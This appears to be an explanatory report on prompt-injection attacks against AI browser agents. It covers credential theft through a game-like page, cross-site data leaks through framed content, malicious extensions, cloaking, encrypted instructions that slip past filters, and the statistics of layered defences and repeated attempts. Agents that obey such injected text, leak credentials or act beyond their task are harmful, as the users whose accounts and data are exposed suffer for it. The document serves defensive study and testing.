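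Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison because all the models face attacks from the same collection. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0 per cent of cases, against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9.2 per cent, and against most other companies' models in 24 to 53 per cent. But Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with filters that sent 23 per cent of its runs to an older Claude model, and Anthropic doesn't know which extra safeguards the other companies' services applied. Models also tend to score worse when some of the attacks were written for them, so Anthropic left such models out.

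### Six browsers that leaked credentials

Outside testers often study a whole product rather than the model alone. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack called BioShocking, which the browser-security company LayerX reported in June 2026. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. Once an agent accepted that the usual rules didn't apply, the page sent it to the user's work GitHub account to copy login credentials as another step in the game.

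In LayerX's test, the attack worked on all six products: Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension and three smaller ones, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. None of them recognised the theft as a violation of its rules. LayerX used a harmless text file in place of real credentials. Mascellino does not give the number of runs, so the result does not show how reliably the attack works.

LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic tried to fix it but failed. The three smaller companies didn't reply.

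LayerX recommended asking for confirmation before an agent reads from a logged-in account. That would have interrupted this attack before the agent saw any credentials, whereas a confirmation before purchases and emails might never appear. Atlas's logged-out mode would also have kept the agent out of a private repository. Chrome's agent was not among the six agents, but Chrome is designed to check a page's own redirects to new sites.

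Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's content. An agent that can read everything on the screen may carry that content from one site to another for an attacker. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports tests of this weakness in seven browsers and extensions, run in January and February 2026.

In one attack, a malicious page displays part of a sensitive site in a frame. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads both the page and the framed content, and an injection on the malicious page makes the agent type the summary into a form that sends it to the attacker. This works only if the sensitive site allows other sites to frame it, which limits the targets. But an advertisement inside a sensitive page can also attack that page.

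The researchers carried out the full attack on Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also let an agent cross the boundary if an injection succeeded, though the researchers did not demonstrate a complete attack on these. Google's design is supposed to hide frames from sites unrelated to the task, but its first version was simpler, which may explain why Chrome still allowed the crossing. Brave, Edge and Firefox had more limited agents and stronger protection.

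Google, Microsoft and Brave acknowledged the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by publication. The researchers were most cautious about Claude for Chrome because an extension can insert scripts into web pages.

Some attacks don't need a poisoned web page. Ofonagoro (2026) reports that a malicious browser extension could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude's extension (*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*). A reference fetch would not reveal such an attack, because the website sends the agent a genuine page.

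### No separate rate for cloaked pages

None of the success rates above is specific to cloaked pages. *Security Experts Warn of Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (Babu, 2025) lists cloaking among Atlas's flaws. SPLX's two demonstrations, Zychlinski's test with a coding agent and Paul's attack on the Claude assistant all used cloaking, but none of them provides a success rate.

Ordinary injection tests still help predict whether a model will obey cloaked instructions, because it should be about as likely to obey them whether or not people are sent the same text. But the tests don't show whether a product would notice that the site had sent people a different page. None of the product defences described above compares the page sent to the agent with the one sent to people.

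The tests also provide little evidence of how well agents resist false information. Gray Swan's scenarios count irreversible harm, such as leaked data and unwanted payments, so an agent that repeated a false safety record but took no action would not count as a failure. Google's automated testing of Chrome prioritises social media posts and advertisements, which reach many people, but attackers who use those routes usually can't cloak the page.

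A maker could fill part of this gap by building test sites that serve altered pages, containing false claims or planted instructions, only to its own agent. It could then count how often the agent repeats the claims, how often it obeys the instructions and how often the product warns the user.

### When two layers fail together

Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of attacks and a second barrier, such as a check on the agent's actions, fails to stop 5 per cent. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

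0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

Out of 1,000 attacks, the detector misses 100, and the second barrier then fails on 5 of those. Without independence, the 5 per cent has to be replaced by the barrier's failure rate on the attacks that the detector missed:

P(both fail) = P(detector misses) × P(barrier fails, given that the detector missed)

That second number may be much higher. Suppose some of the 1,000 attacks use a trick that defeats both layers, and the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer's overall failure rate is the same in every row.

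| Attacks using the shared trick | Attacks that get past both layers | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 20 | About 22 | 2.2% |
| 40 | About 41 | 4.1% |
| 50 | 50 | 5.0% |

In the last row, every attack that gets past the second barrier also gets past the detector, so the detector adds no protection against this mix of attacks. The success rate can't rise above 5 per cent, because the second barrier stops the other 950 attacks. But an attacker who discovers the trick that gets past both will stop sending the kinds that fail, and if every attack uses the trick, all of them succeed.

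Anthropic's statement that an attack must defeat its two layers "independently" is therefore true only in the sense that both have to fail. The probes and the action classifier examine different things, which should make shared failures less common but doesn't rule them out. On Zychlinski's page, for example, a detector might accept the demand for a key and an action check might accept the command, both because programmers' tools often need keys.

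Researchers found another way to weaken several layers with one trick. They encrypted the malicious instructions so that an assistant's filters could not read them, and the assistant later decrypted them with its own tools (Arntz, 2026, *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*).

An operator gets more protection from combining defences that fail for different reasons. A second model that judges a page's wording may help only a little, because the same persuasive text can fool both models. But removing a key from the agent's machine protects the key however persuasive the text is.

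### What one per cent means over many attempts

If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63 per cent in 100 and 87 per cent in 200. Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In Gray Swan's coding test, 2.05 per cent of attempts succeeded with the probes on. If every attempt had had that chance, 200 attempts on each scenario would have broken about 39 of the 40. The attacks broke only 18, so the successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios.

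Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. A single attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 99 per cent, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 63 per cent.

A safeguard also looks weaker when attackers can try repeatedly. Anthropic's probes cut the share of coding attacks that succeeded by 78 per cent, from 9.26 per cent to 2.05 per cent. They cut the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack by only 42 per cent, from 31 to 18, because an attacker with 200 tries needs just one to work.

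Anthropic considers this test deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and each failed attempt may expose them. But they can often practise on a copy. OpenAI's GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office, then attacked the real one. It got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

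A cloaking site only needs to fool some of its visitors. If 10,000 agents visit and 1 per cent of visits lead to a successful attack, the site has about 100 victims. The expected number is the same whether every agent has a 1 per cent chance of being fooled or one agent in a hundred is always fooled.
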